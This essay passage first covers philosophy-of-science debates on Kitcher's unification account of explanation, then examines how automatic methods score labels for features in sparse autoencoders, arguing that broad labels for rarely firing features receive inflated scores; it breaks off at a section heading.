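Roland treats an appeal to parsimony, the principle that one shouldn't assume more than necessary, in much the same way. Anyone who uses the principle has to say in what sense God is superfluous. God isn't superfluous to unification, because the redeemed patterns unify as well as the others. God isn't superfluous to explanation, because for Kitcher explaining something just means figuring in the most unifying patterns. Nor can Kitcher say that God is an unnecessary addition to the list of things that exist, because he uses the best patterns to determine what mechanisms and kinds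 there are. Roland concludes that Kitcher's unificationism is itself an attempt to spell out parsimony, so defending it by appeal to parsimony is circular.

This covers only the kinds of economy that Kitcher measures. In Schurz and Lambert's theory, the redeemed version of science is less unified than the original. It has the same number of basic hypotheses, each with "God willed that" in front, plus the hypothesis that whatever God wills is the case, and it derives no extra observations. We can reach this conclusion without first deciding whether God explains anything.

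A defender might also return to the common core and say that redeemed patterns don't really unify, because God's will surrounds them but isn't a pattern they contain. Roland has three answers. Kitcher's later accounts don't mention common cores, so it isn't clear that he still requires them. Even if he does, it isn't clear why a shared core should count for more than a shared shell. Suppose nine patterns fall into three groups of three, and each group has its own core. After redemption all nine share a shell, so sorting them by form into as few groups as possible would give one group instead of three. And if only cores count, the redeemed patterns still do as well as the originals, because each shared core has a redeemed counterpart.

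The claim about the shell is weaker than the other two. GOD fails the 1981 requirement when treated as a pattern on its own, so Kitcher has some reason not to credit the redeemed patterns for sharing it. The answer about redeemed cores doesn't depend on the shell, and it is enough to preserve the tie.

Some would object that God's will is arbitrary, so bringing it in makes the world less orderly, while science looks for order. Roland first answers that Kitcher judges order by the best patterns, so the objection is circular again. A believer could also say that experience has been orderly so far, although God willed it, and so will probably stay orderly, or that God is benevolent and wants people to live in a stable world. Roland doesn't endorse either view, but he thinks both are open to anyone defending the redeemed patterns.

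Believers can make God's will less arbitrary by restricting it more tightly, but they lose some conclusions. *Theism and Explanation*, a review of a book by Dawes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an optimality condition, which holds that God always achieves what he wills in the best way. If redeemed patterns had to satisfy this condition, they could no longer explain a trait that a species inherited and that serves it badly. The human spine is a common example, because it descends from the spines of four-legged animals and is prone to injury. The redeemed patterns would then yield fewer conclusions than the originals, which would break the tie. However, this works only if the believer says in advance what God was aiming at. Otherwise almost any trait could be the best way to achieve some unknown purpose.

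Roland's remedy is causal realism, the view that the world has a causal order whatever patterns people use to describe it. On this view, an explanation is correct because it identifies real causes, so people can tell which parts of it are idle, such as God in the redeemed patterns, without asking which set of patterns unifies best. Roland points out that a causal realist can still be a unificationist. A world with a causal order is also unified, because many events that look different in kind have the same kinds of causes. But a causal realist has to give up Kitcher's approach of starting from the best patterns and working out from them what causes there are.

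Kitcher says that this view is consistent with his account of scientific progress, but he doubts that it can explain how anyone comes to know about causes. He starts from patterns of argument because they consist of sentences, which people can examine. Roland answers that scientific terms can refer to natural kinds, which are real groupings such as species or chemical elements, and that scientists learn the causal order by generalising about these kinds.

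The causal realist's answer gives a reason why one of the two sets of patterns could be wrong, but it doesn't show which one. Both sets yield the same conclusions, so an observation that one explains can't count against the other. A believer can also be a causal realist and take God to be a cause. Roland accepts that causal realism doesn't supply a map of the causal order and says that drawing one is still hard.

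## Explanations that join unrelated cases

Unificationists favor explanations that use fewer patterns of argument, so making two patterns look like one can make a bad explanation look simple. Kitcher addresses this problem in his 1989 account by restricting which words a pattern may use.

### Two patterns written as one

Suppose a man accepts the usual pattern for the sizes of things, which derives them from their origin and later history. He makes one exception. He insists that the height of the flagpole outside his house is explained by its shadow. He seems to need the usual pattern for mountains, animals and all other flagpoles, and a separate shadow pattern for his own. But he could write a single pattern:

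1. x has property P.
2. Whatever has property P has size s.
3. Therefore x has size s.

He hides the exception in the filling instructions. If x is the flagpole outside his house, P must describe the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun. If x is anything else, P must describe its origin and later history. He now has one pattern, as everyone else does, and it yields the same conclusions. It also allows one derivation per object, so it looks no easier to instantiate than theirs.

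Kitcher's complaint about such patterns is that they rely on distinctions people take to be artificial and ignore similarities people take to be real. His remedy uses the idea of a projectable predicate. A predicate is an expression that is true of some things and not of others, such as "is made of copper". It is projectable if its observed instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. A chemist who finds that ten pieces of copper conduct electricity has reason to expect that the next piece will. Kitcher requires every predicate in a pattern to be projectable, including those in the filling instructions and the classification. If a pattern breaks this rule, we have to split it into patterns that obey it and count those instead. (Michael Strevens's requirement that explanations be cohesive is another attempt to exclude joined patterns.)

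The man's pattern breaks the rule because facts about one flagpole's shadow give no reason to expect anything about the origins of mountains. It therefore splits into the shadow pattern and the usual pattern. The usual pattern must also cover his flagpole, because nobody projects from "everything except the flagpole outside my house". The shadow pattern then increases the number of patterns without adding a conclusion.

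Kitcher also considers someone more determined to defend the practice of explaining objects' dimensions by their shadows. Many objects cast no shadow, but an unlit tower would cast one if a light shone on it, and its height follows from the length that shadow would have. A thin pane of glass would cast one if someone painted it, an embryo's gut would if someone cut it open and unrolled it, and a DNA molecule would produce something like a shadow if someone coated and irradiated it. Kitcher grants, for the sake of argument, that every object has some such disposition. The defender's pattern then needs a predicate such as "would cast a shadow if lit, or if painted and lit, or if unrolled and lit, or...". Kitcher says that these dispositions have too little in common to count as one property, so the defender needs many patterns where everyone else needs one.

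The rule doesn't exclude unnecessary terms that apply to every case. In the example of the magician's salt, all salt is "hexable", meaning that a magician could cast a spell over it, so "hexable salt dissolves" doesn't join unrelated cases. Kitcher excludes this explanation with a principle of simplification, which is to drop unnecessary clauses. The same principle would remove God from Roland's redeemed patterns. But Kitcher doesn't make it one of his lettered rules, and he thinks it debatable whether derivations with unnecessary clauses fail to explain or are merely untidy.

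The rule helps only a little against self-explanations. Gijsbers's narrowed copy of common descent allows 26 listed sentences in place of α. Being on that list is not projectable, since the list has no unobserved members, so the copy splits into 26 patterns with one instance each and loses the advantage of using few patterns. But its defender could replace the list with "any sentence stating that two groups share a trait they inherited from a common ancestor". This description allows the same 26 sentences and uses only predicates that biologists already project.

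### New vocabulary

Kitcher's rule depends on which predicates scientists accept as projectable, and scientists sometimes adopt new terms because those terms let them unify more. So the flagpole's owner could propose a language in which his contrived predicate counts as projectable, and anyone could combine any two patterns in the same way.

Kitcher answers with an argument about predicates of the form "A or B". Let A be "is a river", B "is a contract", C "flows downhill" and D "names its parties". Suppose we accept that all rivers flow downhill and that all contracts name their parties. Then this generalisation follows:

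∀x((Ax ∨ Bx) → (Cx ∨ Dx))

In words, whatever is a river or a contract flows downhill or names its parties. Suppose a surveyor checks a thousand rivers and finds that every one flows downhill. They all fit the generalisation, but Kitcher says that such observations don't confirm it.

Evidence about rivers does support the generalisation a little. The generalisation amounts to two claims, one about rivers and one about contracts, so evidence for either makes the whole more likely. If each claim independently starts with a probability of 50%, both are true with a probability of 25%. This rises to 50% once the survey has made the claim about rivers certain, but the claim about contracts stays at 50%. With copper, by contrast, each piece tested makes it more likely that the untested pieces conduct. Projectability requires tested cases to support untested ones in this way.

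Someone who wants to count "river or contract" as projectable therefore has to answer the existing reasons for not projecting it. Kitcher thinks any answer would change people's views about which evidence confirms which claims, and so force changes throughout their other beliefs. Some of these changes would conflict with arguments whose premises they still accept. He calls this solution tentative.

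It is a special case of a more general condition. Greater unification can justify new beliefs or new vocabulary only if there are no strong arguments against the change in what we already believe. Our existing beliefs don't also have to provide evidence for the new claims.

Kitcher's example of acceptable new vocabulary is Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Physicists had treated light and electromagnetic effects as unconnected, but Maxwell brought both under the predicate "transverse wave propagated with velocity c". Physicists already projected predicates of this sort and had no standing argument against applying this one to light.

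Darwin is one of two other cases Kitcher uses to illustrate the proviso on beliefs. Darwin showed that evolution by natural selection would unify many facts about living things, but he also replied to the known objections that a complex organ would be useless in its early stages, that the fossil record has gaps, and that species appear to be stable. Kitcher says that if Darwin had left a major objection unanswered, opponents could have dismissed the theory as an attractive fantasy.

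Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift did not meet the proviso in the 1920s and 1930s. Drifting continents would have unified facts about rocks, past climates and the distribution of plants and animals. But geologists had a seemingly compelling argument that continents could not move. Wegener failed to answer it, and geologists ignored or rejected a later answer by Arthur Holmes. Alexander du Toit, another supporter, kept adding to the list of facts that drift would unify, but this did not win geologists over. Continents do move, as geologists came to accept in the 1960s, so the proviso can count against a theory that is largely right.

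No rule determines how strong an argument has to be to block a change. Kitcher notes that scientists weigh the advantages of unifying against the objections in different ways, and he thinks this diversity is good for science. He also offers no test for which predicates are really projectable. He says the correct ones are those that science would accept in the long run if it developed rationally.

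A community can be wrong about whether one of its words names a single kind. Longy's *Do we need two notions of natural kind* describes how "jade" seemed to name a single natural kind until the 1860s. The word now applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. By Kitcher's rule, an earlier scientist who explained something by saying that it was jade would have been using one pattern, whereas a chemist today might count two.

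### Labels that are lists

Suppose someone labels a feature "rivers, contracts and the number seven". If the feature fires on all three, the label is true and leads to fairly specific predictions. But it adds an "or" to the second line of the pattern for feature labels, which becomes "the feature fires on tokens that concern rivers, or concern contracts, or mean seven". Kitcher's rule splits this into three patterns, each with its own premise about when the feature fires.

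These premises need separate evidence. If a feature labelled "verbs for cutting food" fires on "chopped", "diced" and "minced", we have some reason to expect it to fire on "carved". But if a feature with the list label fires on all forty river words tested, we have good reason to expect it to fire on the next river word and none to expect it to fire on "contract". At most, the success might make the other two items more believable by raising our confidence in whoever wrote the label, but it would not do so if that person had been careful about rivers and had guessed the rest. If most of the test examples concern rivers, a single score for the whole label can hide the lack of evidence for the other items.

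Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate such mixtures, but they often don't. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly were too varied to show a coherent pattern. For the other 45, the existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such features, were accurate in 23 cases and inaccurate in 22. These results come from one autoencoder at one layer, and other autoencoders may do better.

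A single label for a mixed feature can either list the items or use an umbrella term that covers them all, such as "nouns and numbers". The umbrella term sounds more like an explanation, but it has the same fault as "words related to actions".

### Grading lists and splitting them

Meng and colleagues trained a language model to write a feature's label from its column in the autoencoder's decoder matrix, without seeing any text on which the feature fires. To get reliable training labels, they had another language model grade the labels on Neuronpedia and discarded the poor ones.

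In the stricter of two rounds, the grader sees a label and up to eight passages with the firing tokens marked. It grades from 1 to 5 how much the marked tokens have in common and, separately, how specific the label is. It also decides, for each passage, whether the label covers the marked token. The instructions call for a specificity grade of 2 for a vague umbrella label and 1 for an unrelated list or grab bag. A label with commas is acceptable only if its terms describe one unified property. Otherwise it should get a low grade "even when each individual example matches one listed word". A label enters the training data only if it gets at least 4 on both scales and covers at least 87.5% of the passages.

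So "rivers, contracts and the number seven" could cover all eight passages and still fail, which is consistent with Kitcher's rule. The two lowest grades are more debatable, because a list that is true of a mixed feature gets a lower grade than an umbrella term even though it gives better predictions. This doesn't matter much for Meng and colleagues, who discard both kinds. Their filter leaves out mixed features, and they also applied it to their main test sets, so their scores give little evidence of how the trained model would describe a mixed feature.

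Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, keep the mixed features and write several labels for each. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% by how strongly the feature responds.
2. Turn each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and sort the passages into five groups with similar numbers.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest passages in each group and ask for a label.
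4. Measure how alike the five labels are. The less alike they are, the more polysemantic the feature.

The method also applies to single neurons. OpenAI researchers had marked one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one thing. The five labels that PRISM produced for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. Because the number of groups is fixed, a feature with only one meaning should get five similar labels. Another neuron's labels, for example, nearly all concerned units of time.

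To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit it. The score is the chance that the feature responds more strongly to one of these texts than to a random text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared their five labels with a single label from an earlier method:

| Features tested | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
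| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder features, Gemma Scope | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels tends to score higher than a single label because it has five chances to do well. When the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best still scored 0.65. The best of the real labels scored well above that. But if the best label averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average only about 0.60. One good label for a neuron is little reason to trust the rest, just as success on rivers is no evidence of success on contracts.

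The scores for autoencoder features are close to what guessing would give. Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, also had the most similar labels. Under this method, similar labels count as a sign that a feature has one meaning, but they aren't good evidence of that when they predict this poorly.

### Features that only look like lists

Splitting a label into several can also be a mistake. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found some features that fired at a particular position in a list, whatever the item there was. The paper's examples included lists of letters, first names and the model names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A feature for the third position would fire on "C", "Janet" and "Opus". The label "third item in a list" leads to predictions about untested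 lists, and its success with names is a reason to expect success with letters. This is true even though "C, Janet and Opus" looks as arbitrary as "rivers, contracts and the number seven", and a method that groups passages by meaning might well separate the three.

In their instructions, Meng and colleagues allow for such cases by letting different words count as consistent if they have the same meaning or function where they occur. One of their examples is a digit just before a closing bracket. If the feature fires because of the digit's position, the right label is "token immediately before closing parentheses", and tokens about rivers, contracts and the number seven could all appear there.

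Philosophers of mind have a related dispute about pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that many of them think physical states with nothing physical in common can all be the same kind of pain. Jaegwon Kim concluded in 1992 that such psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", which *Emergence Unscathed* disputes. If Kim is right, "pain" resembles "jade", a single name for two different minerals. His opponents can reply that creatures in pain tend to avoid whatever hurts them, however their nervous systems work, so observations of some of them support predictions about others.

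Another of Templeton and colleagues' features is harder to classify. It fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types), and pictures of jewellery with a hidden USB drive. It responds to these images even though the autoencoder learned its features from text alone. The description "devices or code that secretly give someone access or information" covers all of these cases, though one could also label the feature with a list.

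That label could still be a broad term made up to fit the examples. We could test it on a new case, such as a microphone inside a teddy bear. It is just as important to test an ordinary camera on a tripod, because the feature shouldn't fire on it if secrecy is what counts. This second test is especially important for images, since Templeton and colleagues found some features that fired strongly on many images regardless of their content.

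The researchers also forced the backdoor feature to stay strongly active while the model wrote code, and the model wrote a program with a backdoor, including a variable called "socket_backdoor". This is good evidence that the feature is connected with backdoors in code, but it doesn't show whether cameras belong under the same description.

A feature's strongest examples can also make it look more uniform than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge is unrelated to the bridge most of the time it fires. Similarly, a label about secret access might fit the backdoor feature's strongest examples but not most of the others.

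Kitcher's rule can't settle such cases by itself, because it relies on the predicates that people already project. A network might group things by a property that nobody has named, and the rule would then count that one property as several. Someone who proposes a name for the property has to show that it predicts where the feature fires outside the original list.

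## Why broad feature labels get high scores

Unlike the explanation "God willed it", a feature label can be false. The label "words related to actions" is false of the cutting feature if it means that the feature responds to every action word. If it means that the feature responds to only some action words, it is true, but it would also be true of features for cooking, sport or crime.

A label is usually read as making two claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) takes a label to mean that the neuron fires on all and only the strings that the label picks out. Precision measures the "all" claim, and recall measures the "only" claim. A broader label makes the "only" claim easier to satisfy and the "all" claim harder. For the label "any text", the "only" claim holds whatever the feature does, just as "God willed it" holds whatever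 happens, but the "all" claim is plainly false. The label still gets a high score if the scoring method depends mostly on the "only" claim, as several common methods do.

### Predicting how strongly a neuron responds

Most later scoring methods build on work that OpenAI published in 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some test passages. This prediction is called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. For n tokens with real activations a₁ to aₙ and predictions c₁ to cₙ, it is

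r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Most neurons and features are inactive on most text, so a small random sample might contain no firings. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each label on ten passages, five in which the neuron responded most strongly and five chosen at random. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe this top-and-random sampling as standard. They say it introduces a bias that researchers accept because simulating hundreds of passages per feature would be expensive.

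High scores were rare. Bau Lab's summary of the work, *Automated Interpretability*, gives an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Only about 1,700 of the 300,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, the level at which Bills and colleagues took a label to account for most of a neuron's strongest responses. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on other kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

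### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced predicted strengths with yes-or-no answers. A typical autoencoder feature fires in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so they argued that knowing when it fires matters more than knowing how strongly. On this view a label is a classifier that sorts text into firing and non-firing. Two of the scores they proposed have become common:

- **Detection.** A language model acting as judge reads the label and some whole passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
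- **Fuzzing.** Each passage comes with certain tokens marked. In some passages these are the tokens on which the feature fires, and in others they are wrong ones. The judge decides whether the marks are correct.

Both methods need firing and non-firing examples. In a blog post of July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described an early version that used 50 firing passages for each feature, five from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 20 random passages in which it didn't fire. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. The score is usually the average of the judge's success rates on the two kinds of example. If the judge applies the label perfectly, it is

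score = ½ (R + 1 − c)

where R is the share of firing examples that the label covers and c is the share of non-firing examples that it covers by mistake. Some researchers report a quantity called AUC instead, which is the probability that the judge rates a random firing example above a random non-firing one, with ties counting as half. If the judge answers only yes or no, AUC equals the same average.

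Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the model makes its predictions. They also say detection measures both precision and recall, because it includes passages in which the feature doesn't fire. Detection does penalise overly broad labels, but the size of the penalty depends on which of these passages the judge sees.

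### Scoring labels for a "stop" feature

Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a text of a million, always on the word "stop", 60 times after "can't" and 40 times after "don't". The word "stop" occurs 2,000 times in the text, and common verbs, including "stop", make up 50,000 tokens. We score five labels on a test in which half the tokens are ones where the feature fires and half are random, with a judge who applies every label correctly. The last column gives the correlation between label and feature over the whole million tokens, treating the feature as either firing or not on each token.

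| Label | Tokens covered | Precision | Recall | Score on the half-and-half test | Correlation over the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "can't" or "don't" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 40 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.63 |
| the word "stop" | 2,000 | 5% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.22 |
| common verbs | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.04 |
| any text | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 50% | none |

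The label "any text" scores 50%, the same as guessing, because it covers every random token as well as every firing one. "Common verbs" scores 97.5% because it covers only one random token in twenty, even though the feature fires on only 2 of every 1,000 tokens the label covers. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only tokens on which the feature fires, but it scores 70% because it misses 60 of the 100 firings. Over the whole text, this narrow label has a much higher correlation with the feature than either broad label, but it scores lower than "common verbs" on the half-and-half test.

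The cause is how rarely the feature fires. Let f be the share of all tokens on which it fires. Then

precision = fR / (fR + c(1 − f))

The formula for the score includes c but not f. For the label "the word 'stop'", c is only 0.19%, so the score is nearly perfect. But f is 0.01%, so the tokens covered by mistake outnumber the firings by 19 to 1. A label that covers twice as many tokens as it should scores 87.5% if the feature fires on one token in five, and 99.995% if it fires on one token in 10,000.

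Real tests are also small. About nine in ten samples of 50 random tokens would contain no stray "stop", and on those the broad label would get the same score as the correct one.

Detection gives very broad labels lower scores because it uses whole passages. If verbs were spread evenly through the text, about 81% of random 32-token passages would contain a common verb. A judge would wrongly expect the feature to fire in all of them, so the label "common verbs" would score only about 60%. The label "the word 'stop'" would still score about 97%, since only about 6% of random passages would contain the word. Fuzzing tests individual tokens, so its results should be closer to those in the table. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that gets the tokens right but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and less well on detection, especially if the tokens are common. They recommend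 using both, but this would make little difference for the label "the word 'stop'".

Simulation gives similar results. Suppose each of the ten passages has 50 tokens and the feature fires once in each of the five top passages. The sample would contain, on average, about one "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire. With one such token, the label "the word 'stop'" scores about 0.91, and with none it scores 1. "Common verbs" would wrongly cover about 25 tokens and score about 0.40, which is far below 0.91 but more than twice the average that Bau Lab reports for layer 10.

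Human judges don't necessarily correct for this. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, then compared the ratings with each automatic score. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The agreement is fairly good, but someone who reads one passage containing "can't stop" can tell that the label "the word 'stop'" fits without seeing how often the feature stays inactive on that word elsewhere.

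Real judges also make mistakes that the perfect judge in the example doesn't. EleutherAI found that its fuzzing judges rejected almost none of the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong tokens were chosen at random. Some very broad labels get low scores in practice. Among the labels Paulo and colleagues published for a few randomly selected features, one beginning "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, while one for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88. The low scores could come from the label's breadth, a feature with no clear meaning, or the judge's errors, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

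### Labels that scored well and predicted poorly

The invented feature is based on a real one. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that Bills and colleagues (2023) had found. It fires at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" got a high score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall. They expect the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. Their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, had 16 million features.

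They wanted to measure precision directly, but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. In the "stop" example, a judge reading ordinary text would see the word only once every 500 tokens, so it would have to read about 10,000 tokens to see twenty examples.

Gao and colleagues used a method in which a program describes a feature by short token patterns with wildcards instead of by an English label. It builds the patterns from up to 16 of the feature's firings and measures recall on another 16. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The method failed for another feature, whose patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Such patterns can't express most of what an English label can, but checking them takes less compute because a program can do it without a language model reading the text.

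Huang and colleagues tested 300 high-scoring English labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that Bills and colleagues had scored at 0.8 or more. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

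The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which is high only if both are, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0. The label "days of the week" correctly predicted that its neuron would fire in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but the neuron didn't fire on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia, which the label doesn't cover.

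Among these 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All of them had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Even so, the simulation score would not have helped anyone choose among the best labels.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the passages, most likely one of the five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label therefore gets a perfect score in about 99.5% of samples.

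Their own test avoids this because GPT-3.5 writes examples that fit the label. For the label "the word 'stop'", it would write 20 sentences containing "stop", probably few of them with "can't" or "don't" just before it, and the measured precision would be low. However, 0.64 isn't the precision on ordinary text, because the list weights rare and common words equally. Breadth was also only part of the problem. A recall of 0.50 means that the labels missed half the strings on which the neurons fired, as we would expect of neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

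### Adding and removing examples

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the methods used to score labels. They begin with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because it covers all three pictures on which the neuron fires, but its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, and only "pet" is perfect on both measures. A common way to check a label is to show people the pictures or passages that make the neuron fire most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, so "animal" would pass as easily as "pet".

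They then designed two checks for any scoring method. Both start with a neuron whose correct label is known and a list of the inputs that label covers.

1. Remove a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
2. Add random other inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A good scoring method should give the altered list a lower score than the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, across neurons and other units from eight sets of vision and language models. A method passed if this happened in more than 90% of cases, both on these real units and on simulated neurons that matched their labels exactly. The table gives the results for the real units.

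| Scoring method | Score fell for the halved list | Score fell for the doubled list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Average success rate on firing and non-firing inputs | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |

Both correlation rows use the same formula and differ only in the choice of examples. The researchers built the top-and-random sample from 25 inputs in the 0.2% that fire most strongly and 25 chosen at random. They say that including so many strong examples makes the correlation behave more like recall, and that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels with high simulation scores.

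Rarity matters here as it does in the "stop" example. For simulated neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every method except recall scored the doubled list clearly lower. For rarer neurons, the drops in average success rate and AUC shrank towards zero. The invented "stop" feature is rarer still. The label "the word 'stop'" covers twenty times as many tokens as it should but lowers the score by only 0.00095, too little for Oikarinen and colleagues to count as a drop.

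Random additions are artificial because real broad labels add related things. The researchers therefore repeated the second check with real broader categories instead of random inputs, and they report essentially the same results.

They also compared the methods on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. They measured how reliably each method scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 on a uniform sample and 0.66 on a top-and-random sample, and recall scored 0.67. But the average success rate scored 0.80, almost the same as the F1 score at 0.81. This is probably because most of the incorrect labels belonged to other neurons and were unrelated to the one being tested. A method that hardly penalises breadth can still reject an unrelated label, which is easier than telling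 "stop" from "stop after 'can't' or 'don't'".

### Choosing methods by their scores

If researchers choose how to write labels by comparing scores, a score that barely penalises breadth will favour methods that produce broad labels. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only a feature's strongest firings with labels written from firings of every strength. The first kind were shorter, more specific and better at excluding text on which the feature didn't fire, but they failed to cover many weaker firings. Labels written from the whole range scored higher on average on detection and fuzzing, though some of them were too broad to be useful.

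The narrower labels were not necessarily better, because a label should also cover weak firings. But a missed firing lowers the score much more than covering a lot of other text does, so a researcher who picks the method with the higher average will tend to get broader labels. EleutherAI had already described random non-firing examples as a weak signal for precision, and Paulo and colleagues likewise say that the choice of non-firing examples needs more work.

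### Scoring practice in 2026

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic scoring as the dominant way to assess autoencoder features. It defines detection as the AUC for the strongest firing examples against random non-firing ones, so the usual test is still close to the half-and-half test in the "stop" example.

To test whether the scores are stable, they varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels, one at a time. Each experiment used about 250 features from autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each score they calculated what share of the variation came from lasting differences between features. The share is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and they call anything below 0.5 poor.

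When only the random draw changed, the share was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection in the two models, 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, and slightly below zero for simulation. The average score over all features was stable, but a single feature's score depended mostly on which examples were drawn. For simulation, detection and a fourth score called purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Stray examples may be part of the reason, since the invented "stop" label scores 1 or 0.91 on simulation depending on whether one extra "stop" appears. But van der Ben and colleagues didn't separate this from other causes, and they used a single judge model and one layer of each network.

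They propose that researchers report the body of text, the number of firing examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels, and a measure of stability. The list omits how the non-firing examples were selected, so a study could follow it completely without telling readers whether a label like "the word 'stop'" would have lost any points.

The same limitation applies to the finding by Boggust and colleagues that their formal labels scored about as well as English ones. Their detection and fuzzing tests followed the version on Neuronpedia, using 50 firing and 50 random examples of 32 tokens each. When the comparison examples are random, a label that is more exact about which tokens it excludes scores only slightly better, so the similar scores don't show that the two kinds of label are equally precise.

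A newer method does penalise vague descriptions. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions recover. A description that would fit any text doesn't help the second copy tell one activation from another, so it would score about zero.

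Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this test checks only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do that if it differs in the right way from the descriptions of other activations. They report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, and argue that these scores don't measure whether the descriptions are true.

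Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a high detection score on unseen random examples as moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they require the label to also pass tests on counterexamples and hard negatives, which are examples that resemble those where the feature fires but don't make it fire. They also cite a comparison by Heap and colleagues, in which labels for features of networks with random weights got average scores similar to those for trained networks in several settings.

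## Tests that a vague feature label can fail

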